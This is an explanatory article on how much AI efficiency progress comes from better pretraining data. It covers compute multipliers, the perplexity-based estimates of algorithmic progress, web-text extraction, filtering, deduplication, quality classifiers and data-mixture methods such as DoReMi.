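# How much of measured AI efficiency progress comes from better training data

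## How efficiency progress is measured, and where training data enters

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers make one by pretraining, which means running a neural network over a very large body of text, the corpus, and adjusting it step by step so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, or compute, but the amount needed for any given level of performance has fallen year after year. Researchers usually call this fall algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training text. *AI software progress*, a topic page from the research institute Epoch AI, groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques under one label. The more neutral term "software progress" means the fall over time in the training compute needed for fixed performance, whether data or algorithms cause it.

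It is hard to say how much software progress comes from data, in large part because of how people measure total progress.

### Compute, tokens and loss

A model reads text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For every token, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter: two to make the prediction, and four to work out how the parameter should change. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, so a model with N parameters that reads D tokens costs about

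C = 6ND

The compute needed to train a model, measured in FLOPs, is roughly proportional to ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Two quite different training runs can therefore use the same compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts the best-known case, in which Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as many tokens, so ND, and therefore compute, was the same for both.

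Pretraining is usually measured by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. As developers add parameters, tokens and compute, the loss falls along fairly regular curves known as scaling laws. Because the curves are regular, researchers can convert an improvement in loss into an equivalent saving in compute.

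### The compute multiplier

The unit for that translation is the compute multiplier, which many papers call the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method's performance with compute C. A multiplier of 2 means the same performance with half the compute. The multiplier is written as a function of C because the saving can differ between small and large training runs, so a single figure like "4×" holds at one compute level and may not hold at another.

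Gundlach and colleagues apply the definition to changes in architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and the like, but it applies equally well to a change of corpus. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens of raw web text, which takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. On a cleaned corpus, a model with 500 million parameters reaches the same performance after 10 billion tokens, using 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The cleaning therefore has a compute multiplier of 4. If a better architecture reduces compute by a further factor of 3, the total falls to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and the combined multiplier is 12.

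If we count FLOPs saved, the share of the saving credited to the data depends on the order of the two steps. If the data is cleaned first, cleaning saves 9 × 10¹⁹ of the 11 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 82%. If the architecture is changed first, the cost drops from 12 × 10¹⁹ to 4 × 10¹⁹, and cleaning then saves only 3 × 10¹⁹, or 27% of the total saving. Logarithms remove this dependence on order because they turn multiplication into addition. Cleaning cuts compute by a factor of 4 and the new architecture by a factor of 3, so cleaning gets log 4 / log 12, or 56%, of the credit and the architecture gets 44%, in either order. This is why careful papers compare multipliers, and divide credit between them, on a logarithmic scale.

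Even so, the gains from separate improvements don't always multiply. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of changes to the model one at a time and got multipliers whose product was 21.7×, but making all the changes at once gave 7.9×. Adding up the logarithms of separately measured gains therefore tends to overestimate their combined effect.

### The estimate of threefold a year

The most quoted rate of software progress, about 3× a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They gathered perplexity scores for over 400 models from 2012 to 2023, using around 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. The scores are on three standard test sets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. For 231 of the models, they also had the other data the analysis required, which were the publication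 date, the number of parameters and the size of the training corpus.

They then took the scaling law from the Chinchilla work,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, the second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to the limited amount of text. (Their preferred fit leaves E out, because their data could not pin it down and the rate barely depends on it.) The new ingredient is time. Ho and colleagues replace N and D by "effective" quantities that grow with the publication year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

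N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

A 2022 model with the same N and D as a 2018 model thus counts as somewhat larger and trained on somewhat more text. The growth rates α′ and β′ are the values that best fit the recorded scores. Because compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at a rate of α′ + β′, and the required compute halves every ln 2 / (α′ + β′) units of time.

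Ho and colleagues chose one of around 90 versions of the equation using cross-validation, which tests each version on models left out of the fit. Its median halving time is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This works out to a factor of 2.7 a year, which later writers round to 3. They extrapolate the trend to a total gain of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, when they estimate that physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. They acknowledge that no pair of models in their dataset shows a saving close to that large.

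### What ends up in the remainder

The equation contains only parameters, tokens and the date, so the date terms include the effect of anything else that lowered perplexity and became more common over the years, even if it wasn't a new algorithm. Ho and colleagues list several such changes. Models came to read longer stretches of text at once, and the researchers roughly estimate that this could account for loss reductions 10% to 60% as large as the whole contribution of algorithmic progress. A switch from whole words to word fragments as tokens cut the perplexity of one older network by about 30%.

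Better training text also gets counted as algorithmic progress. Suppose two models have the same architecture, N and D, but one was trained in 2019 on a raw scrape of the web and the other in 2022 on a cleaned version. The later model scores better. In the fitted equation, A and B vary with the test set, but no term varies with the training corpus. The equation can therefore account for the better score only through the date, so the improvement looks like three years of algorithmic progress.

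Ho and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Gao, Biderman and colleagues that shows how much a change of corpus can affect perplexity with no change to N, D or the architecture. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in the training data lowered perplexity on WikiText by 32%, from 8.27 to 5.59. One year of progress in the main estimate lowers perplexity by around 10%, so the effect of this change works out to about 3.7 years of progress. Much of the drop presumably arose because the test text is itself from Wikipedia, and Ho and colleagues expect the effect to apply to only a small number of models in their dataset, including GPT-2.

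The equation has separate growth rates for parameters (α′) and data (β′), but the fitted values don't reliably show how much progress came from better training data. The estimates are about 0.06 a year for α′ and 0.9 for β′, so dividing β′ by their sum would attribute about 94% of the progress to data. However, neither rate alone differs significantly from zero. The fit can offset a change in one rate with a change in the other, and only their sum is reasonably well determined. When Ho and colleagues counted repeated passes over the same text as additional data, one fit produced a negative rate for parameters. Even precise estimates would not isolate the contribution of better data, because growth in "effective data" can come from better text or from methods that extract more from the same text. Ho and colleagues state that their model cannot distinguish between the two.

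### Quantity, quality and efficiency

Discussions of "data progress" often blur the distinctions among data quantity, data quality and data efficiency. Data quantity is the number of tokens. Data quality is how much a corpus improves a chosen measure of performance per token. Data efficiency is how much performance a training method gets from a fixed corpus, so it is a property of the method rather than the data.

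Training on more data mostly counts as scaling rather than efficiency progress. By C = 6ND, doubling the tokens doubles the compute, so an improvement gained this way does not reduce the compute needed. The exception is a better balance between parameters (N) and tokens (D), as with Chinchilla, for which Ho and colleagues compute a multiplier between 1.75× and 4× depending on the size of the run. Chinchilla was trained on more text than Gopher, but the text did not need to be any better, so this gain belongs with model design. The token count also depends on how repeated text is treated, since a run that goes twice through a corpus (two epochs) sees twice as many tokens as the corpus holds. Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis with corpus size, with tokens seen, and with tokens seen at a discount for repetition, and the median halving time ranged from 3.5 to 9.2 months.

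The cleanest evidence on data quality comes from runs that differ only in their training corpus. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites several such runs from Nvidia, each with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs per run. Averaged over ten tasks, the model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ scored 60.1, the one trained on DCLM 57.0 and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu 53.2. The scores span about seven points even though all three corpora were heavily filtered. The paper itself studies a change of architecture, which improves the same average by less than that spread. All 64 of its models therefore train on the same text, because a difference in corpora could have obscured the effect of the architecture.

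Experiments on data efficiency hold the text fixed and vary the method. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compares a standard Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with a modified one. It reports how many times more compute the standard model needs to match the modified one when both have the same stock of distinct text, and how many times more distinct text it needs when both make the same number of passes over their text. A method can do well on one of these numbers and poorly on the other, and neither number measures the quality of the text.

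So a statement like "models now need less data" is ambiguous unless you know what was held fixed. The "data efficiency" column in Ho and colleagues' breakdown of progress combines data quality and efficiency.

### Loss or benchmarks

The choice of performance measure also matters, and more for data than for algorithms. Loss is useful because it changes smoothly, is informative even for tiny models, and allows very precise comparisons when everyone trains on the same text. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* analyses, entrants race to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 on text from the web corpus FineWeb, and the effects of small tweaks show up clearly.

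Perplexity is hard to compare between models trained on different corpora because, as Gundlach and colleagues note, it is relative to a dataset. If each model predicts held-out text from its own corpus, the model with the most repetitive corpus scores best, because repetitive text is easy to predict. If all models predict the same text, the model whose corpus most resembles that text has an advantage, as in the Wikipedia effect. Patel and Han (2026) faced this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, where they trained models on corpora from different years. They scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and accepted noisier results.

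Historical efficiency progress can also be estimated from benchmarks instead of perplexity. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale of capability, and assume that capability equals k · log(compute) + b. They estimate k, the return to compute, from three families of Llama models, using the same algorithms and data within each family. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, this means the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. They exclude distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, because the other model's compute wouldn't be counted. As in the perplexity estimate, b includes everything other than compute, so this method doesn't separate gains from better training text from gains from better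 optimizers.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides the remainder differently, into progress shared by the whole industry, advantages of particular firms and quirks of particular models. This doesn't isolate data either, because the effect of a firm's private corpus would presumably be counted among that firm's advantages, together with its private algorithms.

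Better data probably improves loss and benchmark scores to different degrees. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, suggests that the gains from better data show up in benchmarks and applications but not in perplexity. That is too strong as a general rule, since adding Wikipedia to the training data improved WikiText scores. It is plausible, though, for the kind of data that developers now pay for, such as worked solutions by experts, which should help with exam questions far more than with predicting encyclopedia articles. The share of progress due to data therefore depends on the measure, and a data multiplier from benchmarks should not be compared with a total from perplexity.

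### The published rates

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI lists the estimates as of early 2026. For pretraining, or mostly pretraining, the central estimates range from 3× a year (the perplexity study and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) to 20× a year, with confidence intervals from 1.5× into the hundreds. His own guess for all of training is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including later training stages. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year. Estimates built up from experiments are lower. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 2.1× a year, and Patel and Han estimate 1.57× in small training runs. Over six years, 1.57× a year compounds to 15×, 3× to about 730×,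 and 10× to a million.

These figures cover different years, stages of training and measures of performance, so only part of the spread between them reflects disagreement. None of the historical estimates isolates the contribution of data.

### Why the split matters

The source of an efficiency gain matters when projecting the trend into the future, though not when measuring how much less compute last year's performance now requires. A better optimizer can be reused on new corpora, but gains from selecting text are limited by the text available. Patel and Han point out that most of the corpora in their study are selections from the same Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and that there is a limit to how far anyone can curate a fixed collection. A developer who has already discarded the worst nine tenths of the web can't get that gain again. If we assume that half of a 3× yearly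 rate (on the logarithmic scale) came from such selection and then stopped, the remaining rate would be 1.7× a year, giving a factor of 16 over five years instead of 243.

Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues on similar grounds that forecasters should model three inputs (compute, algorithms and data), where they now tend to model two. The boundary between algorithms and data is less sharp than this suggests, since a filter that picks good web pages is itself an algorithm that someone had to devise. New ideas may also become harder to find, and the stock of text is not strictly fixed, because people can write more and models can generate more. One reader of Millidge's essay replied that developers had, in a sense, run out of data a while ago and carried on by making their own.

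## Filtering and deduplicating web text

Filtering is the easiest data improvement to measure, because researchers can compare training runs that differ only in their text. Most of this work starts from Common Crawl, which has archived the web since 2007 and had published about 100 snapshots by mid-2024. Two papers document step by step how their teams turned those snapshots into training text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) presents FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and a much more selective version called FineWeb-Edu. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which entrants pick text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens and everyone trains with the same code. The team's own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. Newer corpora have surpassed both, but they build on much the same steps.

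Li and colleagues mostly report the Core score, the average over 22 benchmark tasks, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. Trained on DCLM-Baseline, a model with 1.4 billion parameters scores 30.2 after 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and one with 6.9 billion parameters scores 44.1 after 5.7 × 10²¹. The larger run uses about 24 times the compute, or 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 3 points. A filter that adds 3 points therefore has a compute multiplier of about 2. This conversion rate comes from one good corpus and probably differs for worse ones, so the multipliers derived from it below are approximate.

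### From HTML to text

A web page arrives as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, and a program has to pull out the text. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version of each page, but this includes nearly every word on the screen. In an example from Li and colleagues, the ready-made version of a 1990 New York Times list of flea markets also includes login links, subscription offers and a menu of the newspaper's sections. Trafilatura, an open-source extraction program, returns little more than the list.

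In a sample of 900,000 pages, the ready-made text averaged 2,824 tokens a page. Trafilatura's output averaged 1,179 tokens, and the output of resiliparse, a much faster program, averaged 1,329. Both programs therefore remove more than half of the tokens before any quality filtering. When Li and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on each version, Core was 20.7 with the ready-made text, 24.1 with resiliparse and 24.5 with trafilatura. At 3 points per doubling, better extraction gives a gain of a little over 2×, about as much as the more sophisticated steps that follow. Several of the best-known older corpora, including C4, RedPajama and Dolma, used the ready-made text.

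### Language detection and simple rules

The next checks take little enough computing to run on every page. Penedo and colleagues discard addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, then keep only pages that a small language classifier scores at least 0.65 for English. They also apply rules that Gopher's developers used to remove repetitive or malformed text. After these checks, about 36 trillion tokens remained from 96 snapshots.

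Some crude filtering rules work surprisingly well. C4, a dataset built from a 2019 web crawl, leaves out every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, which removes most menus and buttons. When Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules separately, this one gave the largest gain on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, but it also removed about 30% of all tokens. A rule against pages with curly brackets, which usually indicate computer code, removed 2.8%, and a rule on length removed 4.3%. The rules against placeholder text, JavaScript notices and cookie policies removed less than 0.5% each. Applying every rule except the punctuation rule removed only about 7% of tokens and gave better results than the punctuation rule alone, so FineWeb uses all of C4's rules except that one.

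The team then looked for new rules systematically. They had a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl (both by-products of a deduplication experiment described below) and compared them on more than 50 statistics, such as the average length of a line. Wherever some range of values was more common in the worse version, they turned it into a candidate rule. This produced 16 candidates, and they trained models on 28 billion tokens to test them. Three rules made it into FineWeb:

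- discard pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation (10.1% of tokens);
- discard pages where at least 10% of the characters are in repeated lines (12.5%);
- discard pages where at least 67% of lines have fewer than 30 characters (3.7%).

Together, the filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. The first filter is a less strict form of C4's punctuation rule and removes a third as much text.

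### Finding duplicates

Much web text is duplicated across mirrors, aggregators and pages generated from templates. Training on the same text many times wastes compute and leads models to memorise passages word for word. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues argued for removing duplicates. Many later pipelines adopted their two-stage method, which first removes near-duplicate pages and then repeated passages from the remaining pages.

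A program can easily find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each page and keeping one page per fingerprint. But a different date in the footer changes the fingerprint, so this method misses most of the repetition. Comparing every pair of pages directly is infeasible, because the 200 billion documents in the DataComp-LM pool form about 2 × 10²² pairs.

MinHash, a technique from the 1990s, avoids this problem. Suppose one page reads "fresh bread baked daily in our shop" and another reads "fresh bread baked daily in our kitchen". Each page contains five overlapping runs of three words, and the pages share four of them. There are six different runs in total, so the pages' similarity is 4/6, or 67%.

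Now give each of the six runs a random number, and for each page write down only the smallest number among its runs. The two pages get the same minimum exactly when the smallest of all six numbers falls on one of the four shared runs, which happens with probability 4/6. The chance of a match therefore equals the similarity. If we repeat this with fresh random numbers, each page gets a list of minima, and the share of matching entries in two lists estimates how similar the pages are. (In practice a hash function supplies the numbers, so that the same run of words gets the same number on every page.)

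To find matching lists without going through all the pairs, the program sorts pages by groups of minima. Penedo and colleagues use runs of five words and 112 minima, divided into 14 groups of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all 8 minima agree in at least one group. For pages with similarity s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which works out to about 5% for pages that are 50% similar, 43% at the bakery pages' 67%, 77% at 75% and over 99.9% at 90%. The method is therefore a soft threshold at a similarity of around 75%. The program links chains of duplicates into clusters and keeps one randomly chosen page from each. Applied to each snapshot separately, this cut FineWeb from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, a loss of 44%.

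MinHash misses long passages that appear on otherwise different pages. To find these, Lee and colleagues joined the whole corpus into one string and sorted every position in it by the text that follows. Identical passages end up next to each other in the sorted list (called a suffix array), and the program deletes any repeat of at least 50 tokens. The implementation that Li and colleagues tried needs the entire corpus in memory, so for DCLM-Baseline they used a Bloom filter instead, which is a compact record of the word sequences that have already appeared. Their program reads the corpus once and deletes a paragraph, or a whole page, when more than 80% of its 13-word sequences are already in the record. On a sample of 341 billion tokens that had passed the simple rules, it removed 40%. Models trained on the result scored about the same as models trained on text from the older two-stage method.

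Pages can also repeat the same content in different words. SemDeDup, a 2023 method from Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, uses a language model to turn each page into a vector, groups nearby vectors into clusters, and drops pages that are too close to others in their cluster. Li and colleagues used it to discard 25% of a pool of about 100 million pages, and Core fell slightly, from 27.5 to 27.1. They suspect that the choice of model for the vectors matters a lot. This single test suggests that SemDeDup may add little after ordinary deduplication.

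### When deduplication discards good text

In a test with 1.4-billion-parameter models, the Bloom filter raised Core by 2.1 points, equivalent to using about 1.6× the compute. More thorough deduplication doesn't always help more. Penedo and colleagues expected it to, and at first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest. Only 4 trillion tokens remained, and the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. A model trained on 350 billion tokens of the result was hardly better than one trained without any deduplication.

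To find out why, the researchers took one snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens the procedure had kept and another on text it had discarded. They first removed duplicates within the discarded text, which left 171 billion tokens. The model trained on the discarded text did better. When the researchers read samples, they found more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted text in the part they had kept.

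The likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online, so Common Crawl archives them repeatedly. Global deduplication removes from an old snapshot everything found in newer ones, which leaves the pages that soon disappeared or changed. One copy of each good page survives elsewhere in the corpus, but a reference page that appeared in 90 snapshots now has the same weight as a spam page that appeared in one, so the corpus loses repetition as a crude signal of quality. Penedo and colleagues think that nearly all the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. Deduplicating each snapshot separately gave much better models, and none of the lighter forms of global deduplication they tried improved on it.

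Li and colleagues did not see the same harm. Deduplicating their sample as a whole gave slightly better scores than deduplicating it in 32 separate pieces (41.7 against 40.6 on Core, with 6.9-billion-parameter models). Their result may differ because they then ran a strict quality classifier, which presumably removed most of the junk that deduplication had left over-represented. But deduplicating their full pool as a whole would leave only 1.3 trillion tokens, against 3.9 trillion if it were done in 32 pieces. This makes no difference for a short training run, but a long one would run out of new text sooner.

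Deduplication can also damage the pages it keeps. An early version of the Bloom filter checked paragraphs as short as five words, so it deleted short lines that many useful pages share with other pages, such as recipe ingredients or the options in a multiple-choice question. Core scores hardly changed, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, were lower. In one pair of runs with 276 billion training tokens, MMLU accuracy was 32.5% with the five-word minimum and 44.3% with a 13-word minimum, although the two runs also differed in how many pieces the text was split into.

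### Scoring pages with a classifier

Rules and deduplication remove obviously bad text, and a quality classifier then ranks the rest. This ranking is the clearest difference between the corpora of 2024 and earlier ones, though the idea is older. OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3 with a classifier trained to recognise text like that in Wikipedia, books and an earlier selection of web pages.

The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline is very simple. It uses fastText, a program that learns a weight for each word and each pair of adjacent words, and combines the weights into a probability that the page is "good". Li and colleagues trained it on 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, which served as bad examples. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly model-written instructions and answers, and from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple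 explanations. They took forum questions whose highest-scoring answer had a score of at least 5, together with that answer.

The choice of good examples matters a lot. With 6.9-billion-parameter models, Core was 41.0 with these examples, 37.5 with a mixture like the one for GPT-3, and 35.7 with Wikipedia alone. The 3.5-point gap between the first two is equivalent to about a 2× increase in compute and comes entirely from showing the same program different examples. Text that reads like an answer to a question may also resemble the benchmarks, so "good" may partly mean similar to the benchmarks.

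Li and colleagues also chose the threshold by experiment. Keeping the best-scoring 10% of pages gave a Core score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for 15% and 38.7 for 20%, so they kept 10%. These runs used 138 billion tokens, and a looser threshold might work better in a run long enough to use up the top 10%.

More elaborate methods did worse than the fastText classifier. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 when trained on the corpus without a classifier and 30.2 when trained on the fastText version. Asking a 7-billion-parameter language model whether each page was suitable for training gave 28.6 and took far more compute. Keeping the pages that a small language model predicted most accurately gave 29.0. Choosing pages from sites that many others link to, the principle behind Google's original search ranking, gave 26.1, which is worse than using no classifier. Human ratings of page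 quality were also of little use for identifying good training text.

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Their prompt focused on primary and middle-school knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages. They then trained a small classifier to imitate these ratings and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. They kept the pages that scored at least 3, which total 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb. They chose this threshold as a compromise between performance on knowledge tests and performance on tests like HellaSwag.

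Compute multipliers usually leave out the compute used to run a classifier. Scoring FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours on H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, a little less than the 7,300 needed for one of the largest competition runs in DataComp-LM. This is small compared with the compute saved, since everyone who later uses the corpus benefits from a single pass of scoring.

### Testing filters on small models

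Training a large model for every candidate filter would be too expensive, so all of these choices rest on small runs. Penedo and colleagues used models with 1.71 billion parameters, usually trained on 28 billion tokens. For each version of the corpus, they trained two models with different random samples of text and different initial weights, then averaged the scores. They chose benchmarks on which small models do better than chance, improve steadily during training, and vary little between runs. Even at this scale, they trained more than 70 models and used about 80,000 H100 hours.

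This only works if the filter that wins on a small model also wins on a large one. Li and colleagues checked this for ten ways of curating text by comparing scores at several sizes with scores at 6.9 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.84 for models with 412 million parameters, 0.96 for 1.4 billion and 0.98 for 2.8 billion. The smallest run takes 26 H100 hours and the 6.9-billion-parameter run takes 3,700, so a developer can screen many filters with the compute needed for one large run. The rankings also held for a quite different architecture. But every run used about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio from the Chinchilla work, and developers often train on far more, so these results are little evidence of whether the rankings hold under longer training.

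### Filtering since 2024

Later work has kept this general pipeline and changed what the classifier looks for. Nvidia released *Nemotron-CC* (2024) half a year after FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, and published its filtering recipes and classifiers in NeMo Curator, an open-source toolkit. In the 8-billion-parameter runs mentioned earlier, models trained on its high-quality subset outperformed those trained on DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, but the subset also contains pages rewritten by a model, so the lead can't be attributed to filtering alone.

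For Ultra-FineWeb, released in 2025, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which text will improve a model, based on tests of which text does. Earlier classifiers used indirect measures of this. The one for GPT-3 selected pages that resemble respected sources, and the one for FineWeb-Edu selected pages that a language model would rate as educational. Gundlach and colleagues, who are otherwise cautious about the gains from data, say Ultra-FineWeb could have a larger effect than its predecessors.

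### How much compute filtering saves

Gundlach and colleagues read the DataComp-LM study as claiming a 10× efficiency gain for DCLM-Baseline. But they also point out that most historical web corpora in the same study are within 3× of one another in efficiency, for training runs between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOPs.

Li and colleagues emphasise compute savings somewhat below 10×, which they get by comparing whole models. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, used 6.6 times less compute than Llama 3 8B and came close to it on MMLU (64% against 66%). But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter, to get a good model that is cheap to run. Additional training compute improves a model relatively little at that ratio, so a model trained for less time looks efficient even without better data. A shorter run, on 280 billion tokens, beat Llama 2 7B by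 five points on MMLU with 7 times less compute. The two scored about the same on Core, but Llama 2 had a higher average across all 53 tasks (34.1 against 31.8).

Comparisons under a fixed training procedure are more informative. With 7-billion-parameter models, DCLM-Baseline scored higher after 140 billion tokens than FineWeb-Edu did after 280 billion on Core, MMLU and the 53-task average. That is a multiplier of at least 2 over a corpus that was itself heavily filtered. For older corpora, the rate of 3 points per doubling gives rough multipliers. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, DCLM-Baseline scored 30.2, RedPajama 25.7, C4 23.7, and ready-made Common Crawl text filtered only by simple rules 20.7. DCLM-Baseline's multiplier is therefore about 3 over RedPajama, 4 over C4 and 9 over the Common Crawl text.

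Gains of 3× and 10× can both be right because they depend on the starting point. The older corpora were fairly similar to each other, and DCLM-Baseline was clearly better than all of them. For estimates of yearly progress, the relevant starting point is the data developers were using at the time, and few of them were training on badly extracted text with no deduplication. A gain of 3× or 4× over the corpora of 2019 to 2023 therefore seems like a better summary than 10×.

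The multiplier also depends on the test. FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the next best public corpus, Matrix, needed about 300 billion, a multiplier of about 8. On the average of all their benchmarks, Penedo and colleagues report an improvement of only about 2% over other public corpora. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu had lower loss than the one trained on plain FineWeb on Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but higher loss on Reddit, Twitter and general web pages, so the filter's multiplier is below 1 when measured by loss on ordinary web text.

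The measured gap between two corpora can also depend on how a test is scored. Li and colleagues found that models trained on DCLM-Baseline scored about ten points higher on MMLU than models trained on FineWeb-Edu when they had to choose the letter of the right answer. The scores were about equal when answers were compared by the probability the model gave to their full text.

### Why the savings do not multiply

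Whether the gains from separate steps can be multiplied depends on what each step was compared with. If extraction is worth 2×, deduplication 1.6× and a classifier 2×, multiplying them gives a total of more than 6×. In a test that illustrates the problem, Li and colleagues applied three kinds of deduplication to the same 76 billion tokens, separately and together, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each result.

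| Deduplication | Tokens removed | Change in Core |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 13% | +1.3 |
| MinHash | 18% | +0.9 |
| Suffix array | 33% | +1.9 |
| Exact copies and MinHash | 24% | +0.3 |
| All three | 41% | +2.1 |

The separate gains add up to 4.1 points, but all three methods together gained 2.1. Multiplying the separate compute savings gives about 2.5×, but the measured saving is about 1.6×. Differences of a point or so are within the noise, which is probably why two methods together did worse than either alone. The combined gain is smaller than the sum because the methods overlap. An exact copy of a page is also a near-duplicate and consists of repeated passages, so all three methods find it. The three rules in FineWeb also overlap, so they remove 22% of tokens together, although their separate shares add up to 26%.

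Different kinds of filter also overlap in this way, though it is harder to see. A page of advertising keywords breaks the punctuation rule, has thousands of near-copies and gets a low score from any quality classifier, so whichever filter runs first is credited with removing it.

Multiplying the gains from separate steps works if each step is measured on top of all the earlier ones, at the same level of performance. Penedo and colleagues tested their steps this way, adding each one to a baseline that included everything they had already decided to keep. But the gain measured for a step depends on its place in the sequence. A classifier would show a larger gain on raw text than on text that has already been filtered by rules and deduplicated.

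A filter's benefit can also depend on the rest of training. When Li and colleagues used a low learning rate (how much each step changes the model), their classifier added 2.7 points to Core. With a better setting it added 4.4. The better corpus scored higher under every setting they tried, but the size of its lead varied, even though they describe the improvements from data and training settings as independent.

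Each filter also leaves less text for training. FineWeb-Edu contains less than 4% of the 36 trillion tokens that passed the first checks. Another filter as strict as the one that produced FineWeb-Edu would leave about 110 billion tokens, fewer than the 138 billion used to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model in the DataComp-LM competition.

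## Choosing the mixture of sources and the order of training

Filtering determines which pages end up in a corpus. Developers also decide how to divide the training tokens among web pages, code, mathematics and books (the mixture), and when in the run to use each one. Neither choice changes the number of parameters or tokens, so by C = 6ND a better choice improves the model without extra training compute.

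### Why the proportions matter

When the number of training tokens is fixed, every token of code replaces a token of something else. Each source has diminishing returns, and training on one source can improve the model's performance on another. *DoGE* (2023), for example, reports a strong affinity between GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which both contain code. In a good mixture, each additional token comes from the source that helps most, which depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

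The mixture of sources can have a large effect on benchmark scores. For *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters, each on 25 billion tokens from the Pile, a public corpus assembled from 22 sources. They changed only the mixture, and every model used the same compute. Average benchmark accuracy ranged from 43.7% to 47.9%, and HellaSwag scores from 33.0% to 43.4%.

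### DoReMi: weights from a small proxy model

The best-known early method is *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023). It first trains a reference model with 280 million parameters on the Pile's default mixture. It then trains a proxy model of the same size, repeatedly comparing the two models' losses on each source. The proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss is called the excess loss. It is large for text that a small model can learn but the proxy hasn't learned yet, and small for text that is too easy or so unpredictable that neither model does well on it.

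The objective is

min over θ, max over α: Σ αᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(ref)]

where θ stands for the proxy's parameters, αᵢ is the weight of source i, and the brackets contain its excess loss. The maximum puts weight on the sources where the proxy lags furthest behind, and the minimum trains the proxy to catch up. In practice the weights move gradually. After each training step, the program multiplies αᵢ by exp(λᵢ), where λᵢ is the excess loss with negative values for individual tokens set to zero, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If two sources each have a weight of 50% and their excess losses are 0.2 and 0, the new weights are 55% and 45%.

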